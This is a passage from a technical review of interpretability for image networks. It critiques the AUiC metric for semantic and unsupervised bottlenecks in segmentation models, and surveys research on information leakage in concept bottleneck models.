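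For the SSB and the ordinary layers, low stability means that channels match their concepts only within a narrow range of thresholds. Losch and colleagues explain that such a channel may also respond weakly to other concepts. This matters when interpreting the maps, because the networks' later layers receive the full responses, including the weak ones, rather than the thresholded mask. Adding a softmax to an SSB raised its stability to 0.20 but cut its AUiC by about two thirds, to 0.07.

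Stability also does not meet the second requirement. Stretching a channel's high values, for example by squaring activations between 0 and 1, does not change how locations rank, so thresholding can still produce the same masks and the AUiC stays the same. But it changes how much of the threshold range each mask occupies, which changes $S$. A single extreme activation could have a similar effect by compressing all the others into a small part of the range.

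### The case against Network Dissection

Losch and colleagues argue that Network Dissection fails all three of their requirements. They object to its scale because a layer could get a perfect result with every channel barely above an IoU of 0.04, which gives "a false sense of security". In AUiC, a channel with an IoU of 0.04 at its best threshold contributes at most 0.04, so the same layer would score close to zero. This is an improvement, although the criticism assumes that one reports the fraction of channels that pass. Bau and colleagues instead report the number of different concepts, which has no natural maximum, and use it only to compare networks.

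Network Dissection has a problem with 0/1 outputs because it looks for a threshold that only 0.5% of a channel's activations exceed. If a USB channel is on at 5% of all locations, no such threshold exists. The nearest is 1, and since no activation exceeds 1, the mask is empty. With its default settings, Network Dissection assigned concepts to only 4 of 25 channels in a USB after PSPNet's stage 4, while the new method assigned them to 20.

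How this failure occurs depends on the implementation. Bau and colleagues include pixels equal to the threshold in the mask, so a threshold of 1 should still select the places where the channel is on. But they first enlarge the map by interpolation, which leaves only the interior of each active region at exactly 1, so small regions nearly vanish from the mask. If a channel is on at fewer than 0.5% of locations, its threshold becomes 0 and the mask covers the whole image. Network Dissection is therefore unsuitable for USBs whether or not the mask includes pixels equal to the threshold. The count of 20 is harder to assess. AUiC always finds a best concept for each channel, so "assigned" must involve a cut-off, presumably 0.5, and nobody knows the correct labels for channels trained without any.

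Each SSB channel is trained on a known concept, and Losch and colleagues use this to test for size bias. For the four channels from the worked example, they compare the two best concepts by plain IoU with the two best by alignment mIoU, using Broden's labels.

| Trained on | Best by plain IoU | Best by alignment mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp shade | painted 0.07, brown 0.06 | shade 0.58, lamp 0.53 |
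| Hair | torso 0.07, painted 0.06 | person 0.57, hair 0.55 |
| Foot | torso 0.07, black 0.05 | person 0.53, foot 0.53 |
| Wood | brown 0.07, painted 0.07 | wood 0.53, floor 0.52 |

Plain IoU labels the hair channel "torso" and doesn't rank "hair" second either. The paper attributes this to area, since "painted" covers 1,087.5 pixels per image on average and "hair" only 93.8. Alignment mIoU does clearly better but still ranks "person" above "hair". AUiC uses only the best match, so the hair channel's contribution of 0.14 is for detecting people.

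Area can't fully explain the difference between the columns. The background term of alignment mIoU is at most 1, so an alignment mIoU of 0.57 for "person" requires a plain IoU of at least 0.14 at the same threshold. The plain IoU for "hair" must likewise be at least 0.10, but the highest plain IoU listed for this channel is 0.07. The lamp shade channel would need at least 0.16, but the table also lists 0.07. The columns must therefore differ in something else too, most likely the thresholds. The table supports the new procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show that the labels improved because the background was included.

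A second comparison covers four SSB channels in MS-OCRNet, using 100 street scenes with labels for 40 concepts. The labels don't include eyes, ears or backs, and the new method assigns the channels for these to "head", "head" and "torso", which are sensible substitutes. Network Dissection assigns them to "leg", "torso" and "leg". But the new method also labels the arm channel "torso", although "arm" is among the 40 concepts. Either the method chose the wrong label or the channel responds more to torsos than to arms.

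### Does the score ignore size?

Losch and colleagues added the background term because plain IoU gives small concepts low scores. The term raises the score for the two-pixel wheel in a 100-pixel picture from 0.33 to 0.66, but AUiC then subtracts 0.5 and doubles the remainder, which leaves 0.31. This rescaling removes almost all of the benefit for small concepts because it subtracts what the background term added.

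A stronger penalty for large concepts remains. The next table shows the contribution of a channel that always has a plain IoU of 0.5 and a mask the same size as the concept.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Plain IoU | Contribution to AUiC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Some penalty for large concepts is right, since a random mask overlaps a large concept more than a small one. If a concept covers half of all pixels, a random mask of the same size gets an IoU of 0.33. An IoU of 0.5 is clearly better, because a mask of that size then covers two-thirds of the concept's pixels instead of half, but alignment mIoU gives it no credit. The metric therefore changes the size bias rather than removing it. In street scenes, a channel that loosely matches a large surface such as road has a harder time getting credit, while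 a close match gets nearly full credit at any size.

### What the formula leaves out

AUiC scores each channel separately, so the score doesn't fall when several channels match the same concept, or when no channel matches "wheel" or "window". If 20 channels all match "road" with an alignment mIoU of 0.9, the layer scores 0.8. If they match 20 different concepts with an mIoU of 0.85 each, it scores only 0.7, although it is far more useful to a person trying to interpret it. Zhou and colleagues counted unique detectors because that number reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts, which AUiC doesn't measure.

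Dividing by the number of channels also favours narrow layers. Suppose 70 of the 4,096 channels after PSPNet's pyramid module matched 70 street concepts perfectly and the rest matched nothing. The AUiC would be 70/4,096, or 0.017. An SSB with 70 mediocre channels, each with an alignment mIoU of 0.55, would score 0.10, yet a person who knew which 70 channels to read would be much better off with the wide layer. Counting unique detectors instead favours wide layers, as Zhou and colleagues concede. One can defend dividing by width because unreadable channels still feed into the later layers, but a bottleneck's higher AUiC need not come from better concept channels.

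A USB's score depends on which channels are averaged. At stage 4, Losch and colleagues scored USBs with 50 channels, of which only 18 were active in PSPNet and 12 in MS-OCRNet. An unused channel contributes zero, so if the average included all 50, these layers could score at most 0.36 and 0.24. The paper reports a USB score close to 0.6 at this stage, so the average must leave out the unused channels. That is reasonable, because a person can ignore a channel that is never active. But an ordinary layer's average still includes active channels that match nothing.

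The score also depends on the list of labels. If eyes cover 3% of the pixels labelled "head", a channel that detects eyes perfectly has a plain IoU of only 0.03 with "head", so it would add almost nothing to the score if the labels included heads but not eyes. Network Dissection has the same weakness, and Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that Broden lacks. A low AUiC can mean that a layer's channels match no concept, or that they match concepts missing from the labels. Adding concepts to the labels of a given set of images can only raise the score, because each channel takes its best match from a longer list. Scores from different label sets are therefore not comparable.

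Finally, AUiC chooses the best threshold and concept on the same images it scores, which makes the score too high. Fong and Vedaldi avoided this in their single-channel tests by choosing the best channel for each concept on training images and reporting its IoU on validation images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* later recommended using separate images for choosing and scoring in general. Network Dissection also lacks this separation, but AUiC has more options to choose from because it searches over thresholds as well as concepts.

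Rare concepts make lucky matches more likely. Suppose a concept appears in one image, as a patch of 50 pixels, and an unrelated channel's strongest responses happen to fall on 10 of those pixels and nowhere else. The plain IoU is 0.2, so the channel contributes about 0.2. The street-scene labels with 40 concepts cover only 100 images, and three of the concepts appear in ten images or fewer. In the workshop version, the corresponding set had 11 images for 38 concepts. Lucky matches inflate the results for ordinary layers and SSBs more than for USBs, because a USB channel has only two output values and so gives just one mask besides the empty and full ones. Choosing thresholds and concepts on different images from those used for scoring would therefore probably widen the gap between USBs and ordinary layers, if the two sets of images were similar enough for the USB channels to keep their matches.

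## 2021: how far bottlenecks raised the scores

In 2021 Losch and colleagues used the AUiC to compare the ordinary layers of PSPNet and MS-OCRNet with SSBs and USBs at the same positions: after stage 3, after stage 4 and late in the network. The bottlenecks mostly scored higher, in one case nearly twelve times higher, but the best type depended on the labels.

### Three sets of labels

Cityscapes-Classes consists of the 19 classes that the networks learn to predict. Broden supplies 729 objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For a third set, Cityscapes-Parts, Losch and colleagues outlined 40 concepts in 100 randomly chosen Cityscapes images. They divided vehicles into wheels, lights, windows, bodies and so on, and buildings into walls, windows, doors, roofs and stairs. They also separated cobbled road from plain road and road markings. (*Cityscapes-Panoptic-Parts and PASCAL-Panoptic-Parts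 datasets for Scene Understanding* (2020) describes a different dataset with a similar name.)

Cityscapes-Parts is the most informative dataset for an SSB, because it covers the street scenes the network works on and the SSB never trained on its labels. However, it has a single label for the wheels of all vehicles, while the SSB has separate wheel channels for six kinds of vehicle, so the SSB scores lower for making distinctions it was trained to make. For example, if car wheels make up 80% of the wheel pixels and bus wheels 5%, a perfect car-wheel channel has a plain IoU of 0.80 with "wheel", and a perfect bus-wheel channel has 0.05.

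### The measured scores

Losch and colleagues plot most of their AUiC values and state only some as numbers. The table combines the values from the 2021 paper with those from the workshop version, which covers only PSPNet.

| Version | Labels | Position | Ordinary layer | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Broden | Late | under 0.05 | SSB: up to 0.2 |
| 2021 | Cityscapes-Classes | Stage 4 | 0.05 | USB: close to 0.6 |
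| 2021 | Cityscapes-Classes | Late | 0.1 | USB: 0.6 |
| Workshop | Cityscapes-Parts | Stage 4 and late | under 0.1 | SSB: over 0.3 |
| Workshop | Cityscapes-Classes | Stage 4 | 0.05 | USB: over 0.4 |

In the 2021 paper, SSBs score higher than the ordinary layers at every position and on all three label sets. They also score higher than the USBs on Broden. The USBs make their largest gains on Cityscapes-Classes and align less well with parts.

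At stage 3, only the SSBs improve on the ordinary layers. Losch and colleagues suggest that single channels may be hard to align with concepts so early in a network, and that distributed representations may even be necessary there. The label sets could also explain the result, since a USB channel at stage 3 might respond to a particular kind of edge that none of the three sets includes. In the 2024 dissertation, Losch says that bottlenecks at several depths would need more diverse concepts, including low-level ones such as lines.

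The stage 3 results also show that stability has little to do with interpretability. The USBs there are as stable as those placed later, at about 0.94, but their AUiC is no better than an ordinary layer's.

The softmax alone doesn't explain the USB's high AUiC, since adding one to an SSB lowered the SSB's score to 0.07. The drop makes sense because a softmax makes each channel's output depend on all the others. For example, a car wheel might score 4 for "car wheel", 5 for "van wheel" and far lower for everything else, in which case the softmax gives "car wheel" 0.27. A tree might score −3 for "car wheel" and −6 for each of the other 58 parts, and the softmax then gives "car wheel" 0.26. A threshold can easily separate the raw scores of 4 and −3, but hardly 0.27 and 0.26. The USB probably avoids this problem because it learned its categories with the softmax in place.

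### "Four-fold" and "six-fold"

In the abstract of the 2020 conference version, Losch and colleagues claim that bottlenecks improve the AUiC up to four-fold over regular layers, and in the 2021 abstract they raise this to six-fold. Some of the stated scores imply larger increases than either figure. In the workshop version, the USB's rise from 0.05 to over 0.4 is at least eight-fold. In the 2021 paper, the rise from 0.05 to nearly 0.6 at stage 4 is almost twelve-fold, and only the late layers, which go from 0.1 to 0.6, fit the six-fold claim. In the same paper, they report a three-fold increase for SSBs, although the Broden scores imply at least four-fold. The claims may refer to averages over label sets or networks, but Losch and colleagues don't explain how they calculated them.

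So the abstracts, if anything, understate the largest gain. But a ratio is a poor measure of a gain when the starting score is close to zero. The USBs gain about 0.55 at stage 4 and 0.5 in the late layers, yet the ratio at stage 4 is twice as large. If the ordinary layer at stage 4 had scored 0.02 instead of 0.05, the ratio would have been close to 30, though a person inspecting the layer would hardly have noticed the difference.

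The versions also differ on which bottleneck is better. The 2020 abstract says that SSBs offer the greatest inspectability and that USBs can match them. The 2021 results section says that SSBs can offer the greatest improvements in AUiC, while the conclusion says that USBs offer the greatest inspectability. Much of this confusion arises because the ranking depends on the label set. SSBs do better on Broden, which contains the kinds of concepts they were trained on, and USBs do better on the classes of the segmentation task.

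### What the scored networks gave up

According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, networks with either bottleneck can recover state-of-the-art segmentation performance. This is roughly true of the best configurations, but Losch and colleagues didn't always score those. For each position, they chose the trained USB with the best balance between segmentation mIoU and AUiC.

The setup chosen for stage 4 in both networks is a single bottleneck with 50 channels. It lowers segmentation mIoU by 5.2 points in PSPNet and 3.7 in MS-OCRNet. Two parallel bottlenecks with 10 channels each lower it by 2.6 and 2.1 points. The score close to 0.6 at stage 4 therefore comes with a clear loss in segmentation performance. The late USBs, with two bottlenecks of 10 channels, lower mIoU by 2.2 points in each network, so the six-fold gain there comes with a smaller loss.

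A single bottleneck probably got the better AUiC because each of its channels has to describe a location by itself. With two bottlenecks, the network can encode "bus" as a combination of one channel from each, so neither channel has to match buses.

Choosing among USBs partly by AUiC also makes the scores of the chosen USBs slightly too high, because the same images were probably used for both the choice and the final comparison. With so few candidates, the effect can't be large, and it can't explain a difference between 0.05 and 0.6.

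### Would a plain narrow layer do as well?

An SSB or USB has far fewer channels than an ordinary layer, the later layers have retrained around it, and it has either concept labels or a one-hot output. To find out which of these differences raises the AUiC, one would insert a narrow layer with neither labels nor a softmax, train it on the segmentation task, and score it.

Losch and colleagues evidently did train such a layer, since they report the stability of a "simple bottleneck". They must also have calculated its AUiC, which is the denominator of stability, but they don't report it. The workshop version has no such layer.

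In theory, a plain narrow layer should score low, because one can rotate its channels, as in the rotation test of Network Dissection, and adjust the next layer's weights without changing any prediction. The usual penalty on large weights also stays the same. The segmentation loss therefore does not favor readable channels over mixtures of them. A softmax removes this freedom, because mixing its inputs is not equivalent to mixing its outputs. In an SSB, the concept labels determine in advance what each channel represents.

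If this argument is right, narrowness alone contributes little, and the gains come from the concept labels and the one-hot training. The missing number would settle whether it is right. A narrow layer late in the network might still align with some classes by accident, because it has so few other things to represent.

### An ordinary layer's best 20 channels

Because the AUiC averages over channels, an ordinary layer might contain 20 channels as good as a USB's and still score badly. The published averages don't rule this out. At stage 4, 1,024 channels with an average contribution of 0.05 have a total of 51, which is more than 20 perfect channels would contribute.

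How likely this is depends on how unevenly the channels contribute. Suppose, for illustration, that the contributions follow an exponential distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large. With $K$ channels and an average of $\mu$, the best $n$ then average approximately

$$\mu\left(1 + \ln\frac{K}{n}\right)$$

For the best 20 of 1,024 channels and $\mu = 0.05$, this gives 0.25, less than half of the USB's score at stage 4. For the best 20 of the 4,096 channels after PSPNet's pyramid module and $\mu = 0.1$, it gives 0.63, slightly more than the USB's score there. Real contributions may be distributed quite differently, but the example shows that picking the best channels could plausibly close the gap late in the network.

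Losch and colleagues compare the 20 channels that best match Cityscapes-Parts, but only in pictures. They give each channel a colour, then colour every location by whichever of the 20 has the highest activation there. The ordinary layers of MS-OCRNet produce irregular patches, although at stages 4 and 5 the patches begin to resemble buildings and cars. The USB produces clean regions. The SSB shows only slight improvement at stage 4, but at stage 5 it separates car wheels, bicycle wheels, car windows, legs and torsos.

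This way of drawing the picture favours the USB, whose channels all output 0 or 1. Ordinary channels differ in scale. If one channel outputs 2 on cars and 0 elsewhere, and another never drops below 3, the picture shows no cars, although a threshold of 1 on the first channel would outline them perfectly. The ranking gives each channel its own threshold, but the picture is drawn without these thresholds. Calculating the AUiC of the 20 best channels would have been easy and much fairer.

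Even if an ordinary network's 20 best channels matched a USB's score, the network's later layers might rely mostly on the thousand or more other channels.

### SSBs and familiar labels

SSBs are trained on Broden+, the cleaned-up version of Broden, so scoring them on Broden largely tests whether they learned the concepts they were trained on. Losch and colleagues don't say whether they excluded training images from this test. An AUiC of up to 0.2 is modest for a test that favours SSBs. For small concepts, it corresponds to an average plain IoU of about 0.2.

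One likely reason is that the training loss only compares the scores of different concepts at the same location. A "hair" channel learns to score higher on hair than the "hand" and "car door" channels do, but it gets no penalty for responding to grass, which matches none of the 59 parts. Adding the same amount to all 59 scores at a location also leaves the loss unchanged. The AUiC applies one threshold to the "hair" channel across whole photographs, so it depends on differences between locations that the training never directly controlled.

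The result on Cityscapes-Parts is more impressive. The SSB in the workshop version went from photographs of all kinds to German street scenes with new labels, yet it scored over 0.3, while the ordinary layers scored under 0.1. This suggests that many of the concept detectors recognise something sensible in street scenes, which the 2019 experiments had left open. But the evidence is thin, because Cityscapes-Parts had only 11 images at the time. For the later set of 100 images, the 2021 paper plots the scores but doesn't give the numbers.

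Even a "skin" channel that outlined traffic signs in Cityscapes would raise the AUiC. Users of an SSB need to know whether they can trust its channel names, and a stricter test would measure this by comparing each channel only with the label it is named after.

### USBs and the output classes

The USBs' high scores on Cityscapes-Classes raise a different problem, because the USBs seem to have learned largely whole-object channels, such as "car", which Losch and colleagues had deliberately kept out of their 2019 bottleneck. In the USB after stage 5 of MS-OCRNet, the group shows one channel each for road, buildings, persons and riders, and a single channel for bicycles and motorbikes.

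The USB's channels follow the list of Cityscapes classes more closely than they follow appearance. The USB separates riders from persons, as the Cityscapes classes do, even though a rider looks much like any other person and a network could represent one by combining "person" with "bicycle". Losch and colleagues call this an interesting redundancy, and suggest that the classes would be harder to tell apart if the network kept only "person" and "bicycle".

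The network's final label maps would have an estimated AUiC of about 0.77 on Cityscapes-Classes, higher than any of the stated scores for bottlenecks. A channel's contribution to the AUiC is its IoU minus a small term for wrongly classified pixels. PSPNet's IoU averages 0.776 over the 19 classes. About 5% of pixels are wrong, and each counts against two classes, so the small term averages about 0.10/19, or 0.005. The label maps do not explain the network's predictions, and a USB that scores 0.6 on the same labels is close to being a second output layer.

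Losch and colleagues interpret this result more favourably, saying that USBs give easy access to the concepts a network has learned automatically. They also find that channel meanings don't differ between stages 4 and 5 and only become more refined, which they take as a clue to how segmentation networks work in general.

This reading is partly right. The layers before a USB keep their original weights, and the USB only chooses between weighted sums of their output. If the channels of a USB at stage 4 match classes well, the original network must already have made many of the classes nearly separable by that stage. Training a linear classifier on stage 4 for the 19 classes would have shown this more directly. The USB doesn't show which concepts the original network used, because the one-hot restriction and the retraining may have produced new categories. It also reveals little about concepts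 between pixels and classes, such as wheels and windows.

### Similar scores, different use

In the dissertation, Losch repeated the 2019 removal test on newly trained SSBs in PSPNet, with more concepts per class and a stronger form of removal. For buildings, the test covered brick and glass as well as the five building parts. Losch removed each channel by setting it to its 5th-percentile value. The table gives the share of the original IoU that remains after removal. The average over the other 18 classes is calculated from Losch's results.

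| Concepts removed | Stage 4: the class itself | Stage 4: other classes | Pyramid: the class itself | Pyramid: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Car | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Person | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Road | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

In 2021, removing the building concepts after the pyramid module eliminated buildings completely. In 2019 buildings kept an IoU of 25.5%, so some of the remaining evidence was probably in the brick and glass channels or in values below zero, which the older test did not change.

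At stage 4, the same removal also damages classes unrelated to buildings. The scores for buses and trains fall to zero, and traffic lights keep only 3% of theirs. Losch concludes that concepts and classes have a near one-to-one relation after the pyramid module and a one-to-many relation at stage 4. "Near one-to-one" overstates the first result, since the other classes still lose about 30% on average there. Road is also an exception, because removing "crosswalk" and "stone" after the pyramid module barely affects it, so the network must recognise road from channels with other names.

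The AUiC does not reflect this difference between positions. In the workshop version, the SSBs at stage 4 and after the pyramid module both score over 0.3 on Cityscapes-Parts. Those are different trained copies, and the extreme values may do more damage at stage 4 only because more layers follow. Even so, two layers can apparently match labelled concepts about equally well while the rest of the network uses them in very different ways.

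### After 2021

The 2021 paper expresses hope for networks with several bottlenecks, which would let a person follow the concepts from layer to layer and notice where they conflict. In preliminary attempts reported in the dissertation, adding several SSBs or USBs substantially reduced performance, so in practice the method gives a person one readable layer per network. Losch attributes the drop with SSBs to a mismatch between the available labels and what the network represents, and the drop with USBs to their one-hot outputs.

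Other groups don't appear to have adopted the AUiC, so there is no common scale for comparing these bottlenecks with later readable segmentation networks. The score would be especially useful for PiPS, the rotation method from 2026, because neither narrowness nor retraining could explain a higher score there. It would also work for the concept maps that *Show and Tell* extracts from vision transformers, if someone labelled the concepts in the images.

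Scores based on overlap also need care because a mask can match an object's shape but represent the wrong concept. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tests the outputs of SAM3, a model that segments whatever a text prompt names. Many of SAM3's wrong predictions still trace the annotated object closely, with an IoU of roughly 0.7 or more. The AUiC is partly protected because it pools pixels from all images, but a "wheel" channel that also responds to round signs scores lower only if the labelled images contain enough round signs.

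## 2020 to 2026: whether a concept channel carries only its concept

The AUiC reflects only where a channel's map is high, but the layers after a bottleneck receive the map's full values, which can carry much more information than the named concept. Researchers call this extra information "leakage". They have studied it mostly in networks that classify whole photographs, but it can also occur in a network that labels street scenes.

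### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) described a simple way to make almost any classifier predict through named concepts. The model computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns an image $x$ into one score per concept and $f$ predicts the class from those scores alone. Each score usually covers the whole image, whereas a semantic bottleneck has a map for each concept.

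Koh and colleagues' main example is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colours and beak shapes. Because the original annotations were noisy, they gave all birds of a species the same labels by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, including one whose wings are out of the picture.

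They compared three ways of training. The independent model trains $g$ on the concept labels and $f$ on the true concepts, and joins them afterwards. The sequential model trains $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces. The joint model trains both at once on the loss

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

so a small $\lambda$ lets the network change what its concept scores respond to if that helps it predict the class.

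| Training | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, concepts read out afterwards | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The main attraction is that a person can correct the model. If it mistakes a black wing for a brown one and names the wrong species, a user who notices can change the wing-colour scores, and $f$ then recomputes the species. In the sequential and joint bird models, $f$ takes unbounded scores, so no value obviously means "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Simulated corrections substantially improved accuracy on birds. On knee X-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, a joint X-ray model with a very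 small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected.

An SSB is essentially a sequential concept bottleneck model with maps, since its detectors train first and the later layers then learn from their raw scores. Both designs rely on the assumption that if a channel predicts a concept well, the later layers use it as that concept, but concept accuracy measures only how well the channel predicts the concept.

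### How two correct scores can reveal a class

Suppose a model has to tell cars from buses using the concepts "wheel" and "window". All four of these made-up photographs show both.

| Photograph | Wheel score | Window score | Thresholded at 0.5 | Wheel minus window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | present, present | +0.10 |
| Car 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | present, present | +0.10 |
| Bus 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 | present, present | −0.10 |
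| Bus 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | present, present | −0.10 |

Every concept prediction is correct, and after thresholding, the predictions are identical for all four photographs. But a later layer classifies all four correctly by subtracting one score from the other. A person reading the scores would see only that the model detected wheels and windows.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. If $C_i$ is the true label of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the class, there is task leakage when

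$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. In the table, the true label of "wheel" is always "present", so it reveals nothing about the class. The exact wheel score identifies the photograph and therefore reveals one full bit. A channel can also leak information about another concept, which gives the same inequality with that concept's label in place of $Y$.

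The example also shows why corrections can fail. If a user correctly confirms that both concepts are present and sets both scores to 1, the difference between the scores becomes zero and the model can no longer distinguish the car from the bus.

### The first tests, from 2021

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained X-ray models with only one concept each. Predicting from the true value of that concept gave an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts, so the single channel evidently carried a lot of information besides its concept. Sequentially trained models had errors much closer to those obtained from the true concept. Margeloiu and colleagues argued that only independent training might deliver the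 intended benefits of concept bottlenecks.

A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training leaks too. They trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. Since neither concept was present in any image, a model that used only the concepts should have been 50% accurate, but theirs was 69% accurate. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and that distance differs between a 9 and a 0, for example. Random, meaningless concepts leaked in the same way, and leakage increased with the number of concepts, which fits the success of irrelevant concepts in the 2019 street-scene bottleneck.

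In a second test, the class was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had channels for only two of the concepts. The true values of those two determine the class when they agree and leave both classes equally likely when they differ. With only those values, the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, cannot exceed 0.875. A jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two channels had also learned to encode the third concept.

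Accurate scores can also depend on the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers conceded that saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reported the same problem using a different saliency method, including correct predictions about bird parts made without needing the parts to be visible.

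Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested locality by changing the image directly instead of using saliency maps. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines whether the concept is present, and a detector respects locality if changes outside that region do not affect its score. Blacking out the relevant part of a bird changed concept scores by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. With the tail hidden, the model could still predict the tail's colour, apparently from the rest of the bird. On everyday scenes, the corresponding changes were 0.144 and 0.095.

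They also searched for the most damaging change outside the local region, using images of squares and triangles whose shapes were independent. In a seven-layer network with perfect concept accuracy, such changes could move a score from one extreme to the other. This result is less serious than it sounds because the search could set the other pixels to any values. In the same network, masking an unrelated shape moved the score by only 0.05, while masking the relevant one moved it by 0.50. The bird result is more worrying because body parts can be hidden in real photographs.

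Locality and leakage are separate problems. A wheel detector could use only the wheel's pixels and still leak information about the vehicle by scoring bus wheels higher than car wheels. Another could avoid these graded scores by outputting exactly 1 or 0, yet still predict the wheel from the car's roof.

### Penalising everything except the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a channel $z_j$ for containing its concept $c_j$, but nothing penalises it for containing more. In principle, the channel could encode the entire image. They therefore add a term that minimises $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that the channel still contains about the image once the concept is known. Their full objective, to be maximised, is roughly

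$$\log q(y \mid z) + \beta \sum_j \log q(c_j \mid z_j) - \gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)$$

The first two terms reward correct predictions of the class and concepts. The last term compares the channel's distribution for this image with a distribution that depends only on the concept label. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same.

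The network adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each channel, and the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If $f_j(x)$ is the channel's value before the noise, the penalty for a present concept is $(f_j(x) - 3)^2/2$. Suppose a wheel channel gives 3.4 for car wheels and 2.6 for bus wheels. A sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.97 and 0.93, so the concept loss is small for both. The new penalty is 0.08 for each, and it disappears only if the channel gives 3 for every wheel. The noise also makes small differences harder to detect.

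Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by withholding some known attributes from the model, then checking how much of the uncertainty about them the channels removed beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with the version with the strongest penalty. The first two datasets show simple, controlled scenes, and the other three contain ordinary photographs.

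| Dataset | Leakage: ordinary | Leakage: penalty | Concept accuracy: ordinary | Concept accuracy: penalty | Task accuracy: ordinary | Task accuracy: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 96.3% | 95.8% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
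| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the controlled scenes, both versions predict every concept perfectly, so concept accuracy could not reveal that about three-quarters of the ordinary model's task accuracy came from something other than the concepts. The penalty achieves much less on photographs. It removes only a twentieth of the leakage on CIFAR-10, over a third on CUB and half on AwA2, but the last two had little leakage to begin with. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains hard on varied images. They also write that the ordinary model's errors may increase as a user corrects more concepts, while a low or medium penalty gave the best results when users corrected only some of them.

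### The audit of the bird data

CUB has been the standard test for concept bottlenecks since 2020. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) asked how much accuracy its concepts can support. They trained classifiers using only the attributes that annotators had marked in each photograph, not the photographs themselves. The best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy, while concept models often exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure is a reference point, not an upper limit on what the concepts can support, because the annotations contain mistakes and omit subtle differences visible in the images.

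The majority-vote labels explain part of the gap. They agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of attributes. A model with 95% concept accuracy on these labels is therefore probably recognising the species and then predicting its typical attributes, including ones the photograph doesn't show.

Saralajew and colleagues then froze trained models and fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from the concept scores alone. They tested an ordinary concept bottleneck and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers but shows the user only one score for it.

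| Model and concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on thresholded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, one set per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Bottleneck, one set per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding model, one set per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Embedding model, one set per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With labels for each photograph, the embedding model is 15 percentage points more accurate than its visible scores alone can explain. A probe on its hidden vectors recovered the difference, so the missing information was in those vectors. The ordinary bottleneck shows almost no such difference, but its scores still contain far more information about the species than the annotated concepts do.

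To find out how this information gets into the concept scores, they limited how much of the photograph each score could depend on. These networks all used one set of labels per species.

| What a feature can depend on | Concept accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
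| A patch of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

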